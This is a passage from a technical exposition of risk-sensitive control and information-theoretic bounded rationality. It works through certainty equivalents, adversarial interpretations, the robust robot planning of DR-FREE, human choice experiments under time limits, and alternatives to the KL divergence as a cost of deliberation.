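$$C_\mu = \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\mu U}\right]$$

The coin flip's certainty equivalent is 9.31 when $\mu = 1$ and approaches 5 as $\mu$ approaches zero. The parameter $\mu$ can also be negative. When $\mu = -1$, the certainty equivalent is $-\ln(0.5 + 0.5\, e^{-10})$, or 0.69, so the agent would give up the flip for a sure utility of 0.70.

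In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun derive this from a system that first emits an action and then receives an observation. They limit separately how far the probabilities of each may depart from their initial values, which produces one parameter for the agent's moves and another for the environment's. The first is $\beta$ here (they write $\lambda$), and the second is $\mu$. Solving for the observation gives each action its certainty equivalent, and the agent then chooses with probabilities

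$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta\, C_\mu(a)}$$

Negative values of $\mu$ come from an axiom in which Ortega and Braun define an adversary as an opponent that gives more probability to events with lower utility. A positive $\mu$ therefore means treating the environment as an ally, and a negative $\mu$ means treating it as an enemy. The table applies this to the coin.

| μ | Certainty equivalent of the flip | Share of flips, β = 1 | Choice when β is very large |
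|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +∞ | 10 | 99.3% | Flip |
| 1 | 9.31 | 98.7% | Flip |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 77% | Flip |
| Towards 0 | 5 | 50% | Indifferent |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 23% | Sure 5 |
| −1 | 0.69 | 1.3% | Sure 5 |
| Towards −∞ | 0 | 0.7% | Sure 5 |

Ortega and Braun single out four combinations of $\beta$ and $\mu$. When both are positive, the agent is risk-seeking and chooses partly at random, and setting $\mu = \beta$ gives the recursion that follows from conditioning on success. A very large $\beta$ with $\mu$ near zero gives the standard expected-utility maximiser. A very large $\beta$ with a negative $\mu$ gives a risk-averse agent that always takes the option with the highest certainty equivalent. If $\mu$ also goes to minus infinity, the agent judges each action by its worst possible outcome, the minimax rule in game theory. Levine's repaired agent uses a fifth combination, with $\beta =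 1$ and $\mu$ near zero.

The 2012 paper lets the parameter differ from one point in a sequence to the next. A traveller could then be risk-neutral about the weather and very cautious about an old bridge on the same trip.

#### Mean and variance

For small $\mu$, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

$$C_\mu \approx \mathbb{E}[U] + \frac{\mu}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}[U]$$

A positive $\mu$ rewards variance and a negative $\mu$ penalizes it. (The 2011 paper prints a minus sign before the second term, which must be a slip, because a negative $\mu$ would then reward the variability that the text says it penalizes.) The coin flip has a variance of 25, so with $\mu = -0.1$ the approximation gives 3.75, close to the exact 3.80. With $\mu = -1$ it gives −7.5, which is worse than the worst possible outcome. The approximation works only when the stakes are small compared with $1/|\mu|$.

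Under the exact formula, the agent's caution also depends on the stakes. With $\mu = -1$, a flip between 0 and 0.1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.049, just below its mean of 0.05. For the flip between 0 and 10, the certainty equivalent is 86 per cent below the mean. Increasing the prize beyond 10 adds almost nothing, because the certainty equivalent cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693. This agent would turn down an even chance of a million for a sure 0.70. Since the effect of $\mu$ depends on the units of utility, a value chosen for small stakes can be absurd for large ones.

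The certainty equivalent makes sense if $U$ measures something such as money, effort or accumulated reward, rather than utility as standard expected-utility theory defines it. In that theory, utility is by construction the quantity whose average ranks gambles, so a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 must be equally good, and an agent that prefers one to the other has been assigned the wrong utilities. With a fixed negative $\mu$ and a very large $\beta$, the agent still maximises an expected utility, which is the expectation of $-e^{\mu U}$.

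#### Where exponential utility came from

Control theorists used exponential utility long before anyone derived it from a KL divergence. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it into Markov decision processes in 1972. A year later, David Jacobson applied it to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, and connected the solution to a game against an opponent. Peter Whittle developed the approach further from 1981 under the name risk-sensitive control.

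The exponential is convenient for planning because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards already collected multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so they do not affect the ranking, and the agent can plan one step at a time. Engineers usually assume the exponential form, whereas Ortega and Braun derive it from the information cost and present this as an advantage of their theory. The form does follow from that cost, but the theory does not fix the sign or size of $\mu$, so it does not predict whether an agent will seek risk or avoid it.

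### A curved utility of the total return

The target distribution can also encode risk aversion. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total return of a trajectory, such as the money it earns, and set the utility to $U(\tau) = f(R(\tau))$, where $f$ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The agent is risk-neutral with respect to $U$, as in Levine's repair. If the coin pays returns of 0 or 10 and $f$ is the square root, the flip has an expected utility of 1.58, the same as a sure return of 2.5, while the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24.

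The designer's choice of curve determines how the agent's caution changes as it earns more. Suppose the agent has already earned 90. With the square root, the flip is then worth 4.93 instead of 2.5, because the curve is nearly straight between 90 and 100. With $\mu = -1$, the flip is worth 0.69 whatever the agent has earned. Many people would find the square root more reasonable in this respect, but an agent that uses it has to remember its accumulated return.

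The two methods agree when $\beta$ is very large and $f$ has the exponential form $f(R) = 1 - e^{-R}$, which again makes the flip worth 0.69. They give different results for an agent that chooses partly at random. This $f$ maps all non-negative returns to between 0 and 1, so the two options differ by only 0.49 in utility, and with $\beta = 1$ the agent flips the coin 38 per cent of the time. With $\mu = -1$, it flips 1.3 per cent of the time. A curved $f$ therefore affects both the agent's caution and the consistency of its choices, while $\mu$ does not change the scale of utilities for sure outcomes.

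An agent that conditions on success can seek risk even when $f$ is concave. With the square root, the agent scores the flip at $\ln(0.5 + 0.5\, e^{\sqrt{10}})$, or 2.51, against 2.24 for the sure 5, so it prefers the gamble. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential cancels a logarithmic $f$ and leaves the agent risk-neutral about returns. Only a function more sharply curved than the logarithm makes it risk-averse. A designer who builds caution into the target therefore still has to hold the dynamics fixed.

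### Risk in human movement

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, gave fifteen people a physical version of the gamble. Each person moved the handle of a robotic device to hit a wall on the left or on the right. After hitting the left wall, they had to hold their hand 10 centimetres from the starting point for a second and a half, against a spring-like force that grew with distance. On the right, they aimed for a small green region. If they hit it, the holding distance was shorter than 10 centimetres, and if they missed, it was longer. The experimenters had measured how accurately each person aimed, so they could set the chance of a hit by changing the region's size. They fixed the variance of the distance on the right at one of five levels and varied its mean over 400 trials to find the mean at which a person chose each side equally often.

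The researchers excluded one person whose aim changed sharply during the experiment. Of the other fourteen, nine were risk-seeking, three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral and two were risk-averse. The second most risk-seeking person accepted about 0.16 centimetres of extra average distance per unit of variance. At the highest variance, this person would choose a gamble averaging nearly 14 centimetres as often as a certain 10 centimetres.

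Nagengast and his colleagues also fitted the exponential certainty equivalent to individual choices. In the notation used here, their estimates of $\mu$ run from about −0.17 to 0.22 per centimetre. They compared this model with a risk-neutral one and with prospect theory, in which people apply a curved value function to outcomes and distort probabilities. They scored each model's fit with a penalty for extra parameters, so that lower scores are better. The exponential model scored 6,156, the neutral model 6,256 and prospect theory 6,294. A measure with a lighter penalty also ranked the exponential model first, but put prospect theory ahead of the neutral model. These results favour the exponential over a curved value function in this task, though the experimenters tried only one family of curves.

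An earlier experiment by the same group had found mostly the opposite attitude. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, asked six people to steer a virtual ball towards the centre of a line while random forces pushed it sideways. The players lost points for missing the centre and for steering. Under this scoring, a risk-neutral player should respond to a given ball position the same way however strong the random forces are, whereas a risk-averse player should correct harder as the forces get stronger. Five of the six players corrected significantly harder under strong forces when the penalty for steering was low, and four did when it was high.

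The experimenters suggest that people are overconfident about the noise in their own movements but cautious about noise from outside. This would fit Levine's explanation of optimism, since a positive $\mu$ amounts to assuming some control over chance. But the experimenters did not test the idea, and the two tasks differ in other ways. If the idea is right, a single value of $\mu$ cannot describe a person, because the value depends on the source of the uncertainty. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, report caution about another kind of uncertainty. People who had to infer a target's position from noisy feedback shifted towards responses with smaller penalties when they were very unsure where the target was.

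### An adversary who loads the coin

An agent with a negative $\mu$ may dislike variability, or it may distrust its own model of the world. The mathematics allows both interpretations. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ in the identity for the KL divergence gives, for negative $\mu$,

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{\mu U}\right] = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[U] + \frac{1}{|\mu|}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

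The right-hand side describes a game. The agent believes the coin follows $p$, but an imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $q$ to lower the agent's expected utility. The adversary incurs a penalty equal to $1/|\mu|$ times the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$.

With $\mu = -0.1$, the penalty for changing the coin's odds is high. The adversary reduces the chance of heads from 50 to 27 per cent, which lowers the expected utility to 2.69. Adding the penalty of 1.11 gives the certainty equivalent of 3.80. With $\mu = -1$, the penalty for making the coin land tails almost every time is only 0.69. The expected utility falls to practically zero, so the penalty makes up almost all of the certainty equivalent. This agent acts as though heads will never come up, which is why a larger prize on heads made no difference to it.

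Economists call the same expression multiplier preferences and use it to describe people who worry that their model is wrong. Ortega and Braun (2012) place the certainty equivalent within a wider class, variational preferences, in which the adversary's penalty can be any suitable function of the distribution it chooses. They apply the certainty equivalent to a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds even when a bet with known odds has no higher expected utility. To reproduce this pattern, an agent needs a negative $\mu$ for the unknown odds and a value nearer zero for the known odds.

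A single refusal to flip the coin cannot show whether someone dislikes variability or suspects the coin is loaded, but their response to more evidence about the coin could. After seeing about half of ten thousand flips land heads, a suspicious person should become more willing to bet, while someone who dislikes variability has no reason to change.

The cost of departing from the default policy has an adversarial interpretation of its own, even where nothing is left to chance. In Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the agent first commits to its choice probabilities, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts a charge from the utility of each option. The adversary pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the charges. Its best charge for option $x$ is

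$$C^*(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p(x)}{\beta\, p_0(x)}$$

The more an agent favours an option relative to the default, the more the adversary takes from it. If the man with three routes home, worth 2, 1 and 0, follows his target distribution with $\beta = 1$, the adversary subtracts 0.69 from the first route and adds 0.31 to the second and 1.31 to the third. Each route is then worth 1.31 to him. Ortega and Lee prove that the best solution always equalises the options in this way. If he took the river path every day, the adversary would subtract 1.10 and leave him with 0.90, less than the 1.31 he gets by choosing at random from his target distribution. This adversary changes the payoffs and becomes powerless as $\beta$ grows, whereas the one that loads the coin changes the probabilities, with a power that depends on $\mu$.

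### Robots with a biased model

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, apply the idea of an adversary to robots whose model of the world is wrong. Karl Friston, who originated active inference, is one of the authors. Their method, DR-FREE, gives the adversary a limit instead of a price. For each state and action, it may choose any dynamics whose KL divergence from the robot's trained model $\bar p$ is at most a radius $\eta$. The robot then looks for the policy that does best against the worst permitted dynamics:

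$$\min_\pi \max_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \eta(s,a)$$

This is the divergence objective with an adversary in charge of the dynamics. (Their free energy has the opposite sign to the one used here, so smaller values are better.)

A limit and a penalty lead to different behaviour when the stakes change. If we consider only expected utility and allow a radius of 0.1 around the fair coin, the adversary can lower the chance of heads to about 28 per cent. A flip between 0 and 10 is then worth 2.8, and one between 0 and 100 is worth 28. With a penalty, the adversary lowers the chance of heads further when more is at stake, and with $\mu = -1$ both flips are worth 0.69. A limit suits a designer who knows roughly how inaccurate the model is, but once the radius reaches $\ln 2$, the adversary can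 make the coin always land tails, and both flips are worth nothing.

There are infinitely many permitted models, so the adversary can't check each one, but Shafiei and colleagues prove that its problem reduces to minimising a convex function of a single number. The solution gives each state and action an extra cost, which they call the cost of ambiguity. The robot's policy is a default policy multiplied by the exponential of the negative sum of this cost and the action's ordinary cost, so the robot tends to avoid actions whose consequences its model predicts poorly.

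They tested the method on small wheeled robots that had to reach a goal in a three-by-two-metre arena without hitting obstacles. The robots learned a model of their own motion from data in which the experimenters had deliberately shifted the recorded positions. In simulation, the robot with DR-FREE reached the goal from every starting point. A robot that minimised the same objective but made no allowance for errors in its model crashed into obstacles unless the direct path was clear, and planning further ahead did not help. DR-FREE also worked on a physical robot. When the experimenters supplied the correct model instead, the robot succeeded even with a radius of zero, which supports their view that the biased model caused the crashes.

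The comparison with maximum diffusion, a generalisation of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, is less conclusive. DR-FREE reduces to maximum diffusion when the radius is zero and the reference is chosen suitably. When looking only two steps ahead, maximum diffusion reached the goal in at most half of the runs, while DR-FREE with the same reference reached it consistently. But two steps was the worst setting for maximum diffusion, which reached the goal every time with better settings.

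In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward without entering a state that makes the simulator end the run. Over 30 runs, this never happened with DR-FREE, but it happened in 6 per cent of runs with the method that assumed the model was accurate, 20 per cent with maximum diffusion and 23 per cent with a version of path integral control. DR-FREE also had the highest average reward. Six per cent of 30 runs is only about two, so the difference in failures between DR-FREE and the method that assumed the model was accurate could be luck.

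A larger radius does not always make a robot safer. When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by half, a robot next to an obstacle drove straight into it. The trained model was least uncertain near the goal, and with the larger radius, avoiding uncertainty outweighed avoiding the obstacle. DR-FREE cannot determine the right radius, so the designer has to supply it. The researchers leave learning it from data to future work.

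## A choice under a time limit: information-theoretic bounded rationality

A woman runs into a station where eight trains are about to leave. Only one will get her home tonight, and she has a few seconds to find it on a crowded timetable. The right train has a utility of 1 and the other seven have a utility of 0. Unlike the coin flip, this choice involves no chance, so an expected-utility maximiser would board the right train every time. The woman may not, because finding it takes time, and expected-utility theory does not account for the work of finding it.

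Information-theoretic bounded rationality penalizes deliberation according to how much it changes her choice probabilities. Before she looks at the timetable, she has a probability of 1/8 of choosing each train. These probabilities form the reference distribution $p_0$. When time runs out, her choice probabilities are $p$, and the KL divergence of $p$ from $p_0$ measures the change.

### Utility under a limit on information

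Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, define a bounded rational decision-maker as one that gets as much expected utility as it can within a fixed cost. If the cost is the KL divergence and the limit is $C$, the problem is

$$\max_p \sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le C$$

The standard way to solve it is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Let $1/\beta$ be the price of information and $\lambda$ the price that keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the best $p$, a small change in any probability $p(x)$ gains nothing, so

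$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(x)$ and collecting the constants in $Z$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}$$

This is the formula for the target distribution again, but here $\beta$ depends on the limit. The multiplier $1/\beta$ is the rate at which expected utility increases as the information limit is raised. When the limit is tight, this rate is high and $\beta$ is small. If we instead minimize the information needed to reach a required expected utility, the multiplier is $\beta$ itself. Gottwald and Braun compare the first version to an author who improves an article until the deadline, and the second to a student who does just enough work to pass.

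For the trains, the probability of boarding the right one is $e^\beta / (e^\beta + 7)$. It equals one half when $e^\beta = 7$, so $\beta = \ln 7$, or 1.95. Each wrong train then has a probability of 1/14. With logarithms to base 2, which measure information in bits, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{1/14}{1/8} = 1 - 0.40 = 0.60 \text{ bits}$$

To board the right train every time, she needs $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and an infinite $\beta$.

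| Chance of the right train | β | Information cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3.04 | 1.49 |
| 99% | 6.54 | 2.89 |
| 100% | infinite | 3 |

Deliberation has quickly diminishing returns. Doubling her chances from one in eight to one in four takes less than a tenth of a bit, while doubling them from one half to certainty takes 2.4 bits.

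A good reference distribution can replace deliberation. If the same train is the right one on half the evenings, someone who boards it out of habit gets home half the time without processing any information. Gottwald and Braun show that when a person uses one reference for many situations, the best reference is the average of the final choice distributions. The average amount of information needed to get from the reference to the final choice distribution then equals the *mutual information* between situation and choice, which measures how much the choice depends on the situation. Economists use the same quantity as a penalty in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed.

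### Why the cost is a logarithm

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) derive the cost from a model of search. A searcher draws points at random from a reference set until one lands in a smaller target set inside it. If each point has probability $p$ of landing in the target, the search takes $1/p$ draws on average. They require the cost of specifying the target to be a continuous function of $p$, to be higher for less probable targets, and to equal the sum of the stages' costs when the searcher narrows the set in stages.

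Narrowing eight trains to four, then to two, then to one must therefore cost the same as going from eight to one directly. As in the argument about coffee and croissants, a quantity that adds up while probabilities multiply has to be a logarithm, so the cost is

$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log p$$

for some positive $\beta$. In their 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun state similar conditions for a cost in dollars, time or any other measure of effort. There $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between information and effort, which differs from one physical system to another. Setting a coin to heads and turning a railway train to face north can both fix one bit, but the train takes far more work.

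Deliberation rarely narrows the options to a clean subset, so Ortega and colleagues represent each distribution as an area. Give each train an equal region of the reference set. Deliberation keeps the whole of the right train's region and one seventh of every other region. The right train then fills half of what remains, as in the example. What remains is a quarter of the original area, so the total cost is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. This total divides into two parts:

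$$\text{total cost} = \sum_x p(x)\, c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cost of cutting down the region of option $x$. It is 0 bits for the right train and $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits for each of the others, which averages to 1.40 bits. The KL divergence adds the other 0.60. Ortega and colleagues define utility as a constant minus $c(x)$, so minimising the total cost means maximising expected utility minus the KL term. This quantity is the free energy $F$ with the sign used so far, so larger values are better.

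This derivation depends heavily on its definition of utility. The definition makes a train's value depend on how much of its region the search keeps, and none of the three conditions connects that amount to the woman's wish to get home.

The additivity condition is also open to question. Gottwald and Braun note that searching an unsorted list takes longer than halving a sorted list at every step, although both searches may end at the same item. They consider a wider class of costs, which need only rise whenever probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one (with a uniform reference). Two costs in this class can give different answers about which of two distributions took more deliberation. Suppose two travellers each choose among eight trains. The first boards the right train half the time and otherwise picks at random among the other seven, while the second has ruled out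 three trains and picks at random among the remaining five. The KL divergence is 0.60 bits for the first and 0.68 for the second. If the cost is instead the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also in this class, the first traveller has the higher cost, 0.29 against 0.20.

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends the KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that every resource must increase with the information processed. The two travellers are a counterexample to this general claim. Gottwald and Braun prove a narrower result. If choices follow the exponential formula, raising $\beta$ increases every cost function in their class, so $\beta$ always ranks the same person's efforts correctly, even if the number of bits does not match the number of seconds or calories.

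### Deliberating by sampling

The woman can hardly be solving the constrained problem in her head, since it is harder than finding the train. If she tried to weigh the benefit of further thought against the effort it takes, that calculation would take effort too, which she would also have to weigh, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming that she looks for the best train until something interrupts her, without knowing in advance when that will happen. To an observer, her choices look like a compromise between utility and effort, although she never calculated one.

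Filtering random proposals by success, as with the thousand walkers in the maze, produces exactly the right probabilities. Statisticians call this *rejection sampling*. The woman considers a train at random from the reference distribution and accepts it with probability

$$e^{\beta\,[U(x) - U^*]}$$

where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If she rejects the train, she draws again. With $\beta = \ln 7$, she always accepts the right train and accepts a wrong one with probability 1/7. Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4, so she needs four draws on average, and half of her searches end with the right train. To be right every time, she needs eight. The average number of draws is always eight times her chance of boarding the right train.

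The level $U^*$ works as an aspiration. If she set it at 2, mistakenly hoping for a train twice as good, she would still choose with the same probabilities but would need 28 draws on average. If she set it below the best available utility, the procedure would give the wrong distribution.

Sampling suits large, disorganized sets of options. If the station had eight thousand trains and a thousand of them went to her town, she would still need only four draws to be right half the time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1. As $\beta$ increased, the number of options the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion, while the gains in utility shrank. The options can also be tested in parallel, because accepting one does not depend on the others. For just eight trains, though, sampling is a poor method, because someone who reads the timetable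 from top to bottom finds the right train after 4.5 lines on average, compared with eight random draws.

Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper describes another procedure, in which a person draws a fixed number of options and keeps the best. Five draws include the right train 49 per cent of the time, and twenty draws include it 93 per cent of the time. Ortega and Braun prove that the resulting distribution approaches an exponential one as the number of draws grows, with $\beta$ corresponding to the number of draws. Their bound on the difference between the two distributions can exceed one when there are few draws, so it guarantees little about hurried choices. In another example, a person draws numbered balls from an urn and loses 0.02 from the payoff for each one. The best point to stop is after about 35 draws, but working that out takes the sort of calculation that the interruption was supposed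 to make unnecessary.

### Several choices in a row

Suppose the eight trains leave from two platforms, four from each, and the woman has to choose a platform first. How much is the right platform worth to her? If she gets there, she still has to find the train, and with $\beta = \ln 7$ she will do so 70 per cent of the time. But the search has a cost as well, so the platform is worth its certainty equivalent:

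$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(\tfrac{1}{4} e^{\beta} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 7} = 0.47$$

The wrong platform has a value of 0. Using these values as utilities, she goes to the right platform 71 per cent of the time and, once there, boards the right train 70 per cent of the time. She therefore boards the right train 50 per cent of the time overall, the same as when she chose among all eight at once. If she valued the right platform at 0.7, she would go there 80 per cent of the time and get home more often, but the gain in expected utility would be smaller than the penalty for the extra information.

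For longer sequences, one nests certainty equivalents inside one another. Let $s$ stand for everything that has happened so far and $sx$ for the same history followed by option $x$. With $R$ as the reward for the next step, Ortega and colleagues work backwards using

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{\beta(s)} \log \sum_x p_0(x \mid s)\, e^{\beta(s)\,[R(x \mid s) + F(sx)]}$$

If $\beta$ is the same throughout, this is the soft value from the maze, including its default policy. The same recursion covers chance events if the environment's parameter $\mu$ replaces $\beta$.

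When $\beta$ differs from step to step, the woman's chance of getting home depends on which choice she has time for. If she has plenty of time to choose a platform but none to choose a train, she always reaches the right platform but gets home only one time in four. If she has to pick a platform at random but has plenty of time to choose a train, she gets home half the time.

The sampling procedure extends to such cases without anyone having to calculate $F$. If $\beta$ is twice as high for the platform as for the train, she imagines going to a platform and tries to accept a train there twice in a row. She accepts the platform only if both attempts succeed. (The paper's formula for the number of successes turns the ratio upside down, but its algorithm has it the right way round.)

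### A limit or a liking for variety

A man who eats in a canteen with eight dishes orders his favourite half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. His choices have the same distribution as the woman's, so a utility of 1 for the favourite and 0 for the rest, with $\beta = \ln 7$, describes him equally well. He may want his favourite every day but often order before he has read the menu. Or he may be ordering exactly as he wishes, because he would tire of eating the same dish every day.

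On the first reading, the distribution shows how far he got towards what he wanted, and on the second it is what he wanted, as in the original account of the target distribution. In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) use both readings in one argument. They first treat behaviour as an expression of preferences, then interpret the KL divergence as the cost of changing that behaviour.

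As with the walk home, an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether a man has strong preferences and little time or weaker preferences and more time. Knowing how much he values the opportunity to choose doesn't necessarily help, because Ortega and colleagues show that decision problems with the same choice probabilities but different values of $\beta$ can also have the same certainty equivalent. In the canteen, doubling $\beta$ and changing the utilities from 1 and 0 to 0.64 and 0.14 leaves the probabilities of the man's orders unchanged. It also leaves the value of the whole menu at 0.29, so he would give it up for the same sure utility as before.

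Changing the man's circumstances would be more informative. If he orders his favourite more often when he has ten minutes to read the menu instead of ten seconds, the time limit probably explains why he ordered other dishes, since extra time gives a man who likes variety no reason to change his orders. Another test is to offer to bring him his favourite every day without his having to order. He would accept if he had only been rushed, but not if he enjoys variety.

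Raising the stakes is a less decisive test. If all the utilities double while $\beta$ stays the same, the share of favourites rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent, whether the KL term represents the effort of deliberation or a taste for randomness. But if the man has a hard limit of 0.60 bits, doubling the utilities halves $\beta$ and his choices stay the same. Higher stakes can therefore distinguish a fixed capacity from a trade-off between effort and utility, but they cannot distinguish that trade-off from a taste for variety. The order of his meals might reveal such a taste, because someone who tires of a dish should avoid what he ate yesterday. The one-step exponential formula cannot represent this because it has no memory.

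### Puzzles against the clock

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the theory by giving thirty people, recruited online, varying amounts of time to solve puzzles. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, exactly one of them correct. It was a logical formula with three true-or-false variables, disguised as six patches of black and white circles around a centre. Participants had to colour three circles in the centre so that every patch matched them in at least one position.

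Each participant first practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds. The 285 test trials lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds in an unpredictable order and included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised. Participants could change their answer until time ran out, without being told how long a trial would last. This comes close to the interrupted deliberation that the theory assumes, although a signal one second before the end revealed the shortest trials almost immediately.

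For each person, Ortega and Stocker fitted one value of $\beta$ for each duration and a set of utilities for each puzzle that stayed the same at every duration. The error, measured as the average KL divergence between the observed choice frequencies and the fitted ones, was 0.0347 bits. It was 0.0498 bits for the *softmax* rule common in reinforcement learning, which has no reference distribution. With less time, people drifted back towards the answers they gave most often overall. The softmax rule cannot reproduce this because its choice probabilities become uniform as $\beta$ approaches zero.

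These results give the theory qualified support. Ortega and Stocker fitted the models and measured their errors on the same choices, so the comparison does not show how well either model would predict new choices. They also calculated the reference distribution from the test choices and did not separately measure what people choose without deliberating. The theory's advantage over the softmax rule therefore shows that people have a shared pattern to fall back on, but not that they start from it.

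The experiment is better explained by a limit than by a liking for variety. The puzzles had right answers, participants had to repeat a block if they failed too often, and their choices moved towards the right answers when they had more time. However, the fitted utilities reflect skill as well as preference. They were nearly flat for the puzzle that nobody had practised, which was the most frequent practice puzzle with the colours reversed. Participants had as much reason to solve it as any other, but they had not learned its answer. The model represents this lack of skill as a lack of preference, because anything that does not vary with time ends up in the utilities or the reference.

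Ortega and Stocker found that $\beta$ rose roughly with the logarithm of the time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to $\beta$. If people drew options at a steady rate and $\beta$ corresponded to the number of draws, doubling the time would have doubled $\beta$. The experiment's three durations are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but the result suggests that people either draw more slowly as time passes or do something other than sampling.

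### When some options resemble others

The KL divergence ignores how far apart options are. This may be harmless when the options are trains to different towns. But if they are amounts of money, it implies that switching from 20 to 21 takes as much deliberation as switching from 20 to 40, provided 21 and 40 were equally likely beforehand. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose a constraint that accounts for distance.

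The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If a person goes from being certain to choose 20 to being certain to choose 21, the Wasserstein distance is 1. If they become certain to choose 40 instead, it is 20. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the new choice had zero probability before. If the person instead starts with a probability of 0.9 on 20 and the rest divided equally among the other whole numbers from 0 to 40, the KL divergence is finite, but it is 8.6 bits for both 21 and 40.

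Evans and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from an earlier experiment on contributions to a common fund. In each of 20 rounds, each player in a group of four received 40 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The organisers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so each token returned only 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Average contributions fell over time, but most people's expected contribution changed by less than five tokens from one round to the next, and they raised it about as readily as they lowered it.

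Evans and colleagues took each player's average behaviour so far as the player's policy and measured its distance from three reference distributions: a uniform one, the previous round's policy, and one that gave all its probability to contributing nothing. The KL divergence was generally infinite for the last two. Assigning a small probability to every contribution made it finite, but it still grew very large in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance remained moderate throughout. This shows that the Wasserstein distance is convenient and that people change their contributions gradually. Evans and colleagues did not fit a model of choice with either measure, so they have not shown that the Wasserstein distance predicts behaviour better.

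Replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance can also remove the intermediate error rates that the KL divergence explains. Evans and colleagues subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the Wasserstein distance from the utility. The best response then moves each portion of the reference distribution to whichever option has the highest utility after subtracting $\lambda$ times the distance moved. For the eight trains, with every pair one unit apart, the woman boards the right train every time if $\lambda$ is below 1 and keeps her random choice if it is above 1. A hard limit on the distance restores intermediate error rates, since a limit of 3/8 lets her raise her chance of boarding the right train from one in eight to one half. But with a fixed $\lambda$, a person who starts from a single habitual action would still make no random errors.

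Another limitation of both the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence is that they depend only on the initial and final distributions. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) points out that this is true of any such measure of effort. A person who finds the train at a glance and one who checks every line twice get the same value if they start and end with the same probabilities.

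### Two meanings of free energy

Gottwald and Braun's 2020 paper is mainly about the confusion caused by using "free energy" for two quantities that look almost the same but have different purposes. The one in this theory, which they call *free energy from constraints*, is a compromise between the utility of a choice and the effort of reaching it, which matter separately. It comes from the principle of maximum entropy in physics and statistics, which is to choose the least committed distribution that agrees with what one has measured.

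The other is *variational free energy*, the quantity minimised in variational inference, which Levine used to hold the dynamics fixed. To apply Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, then divides by the sum of these products. When that sum is too long to compute, one can instead fit a trial distribution $q$ to the products $\phi$ by minimising

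$$F_{\text{var}}(q) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{\phi(x)}$$

Smaller values of $F_{\text{var}}$ are better. If $q$ can take any form, the $q$ that minimizes $F_{\text{var}}$ is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Setting $\phi = p_0\, e^{\beta U}$ turns $F_{\text{var}}$ into $-\beta$ times the free energy from constraints, so the two are easy to confuse.

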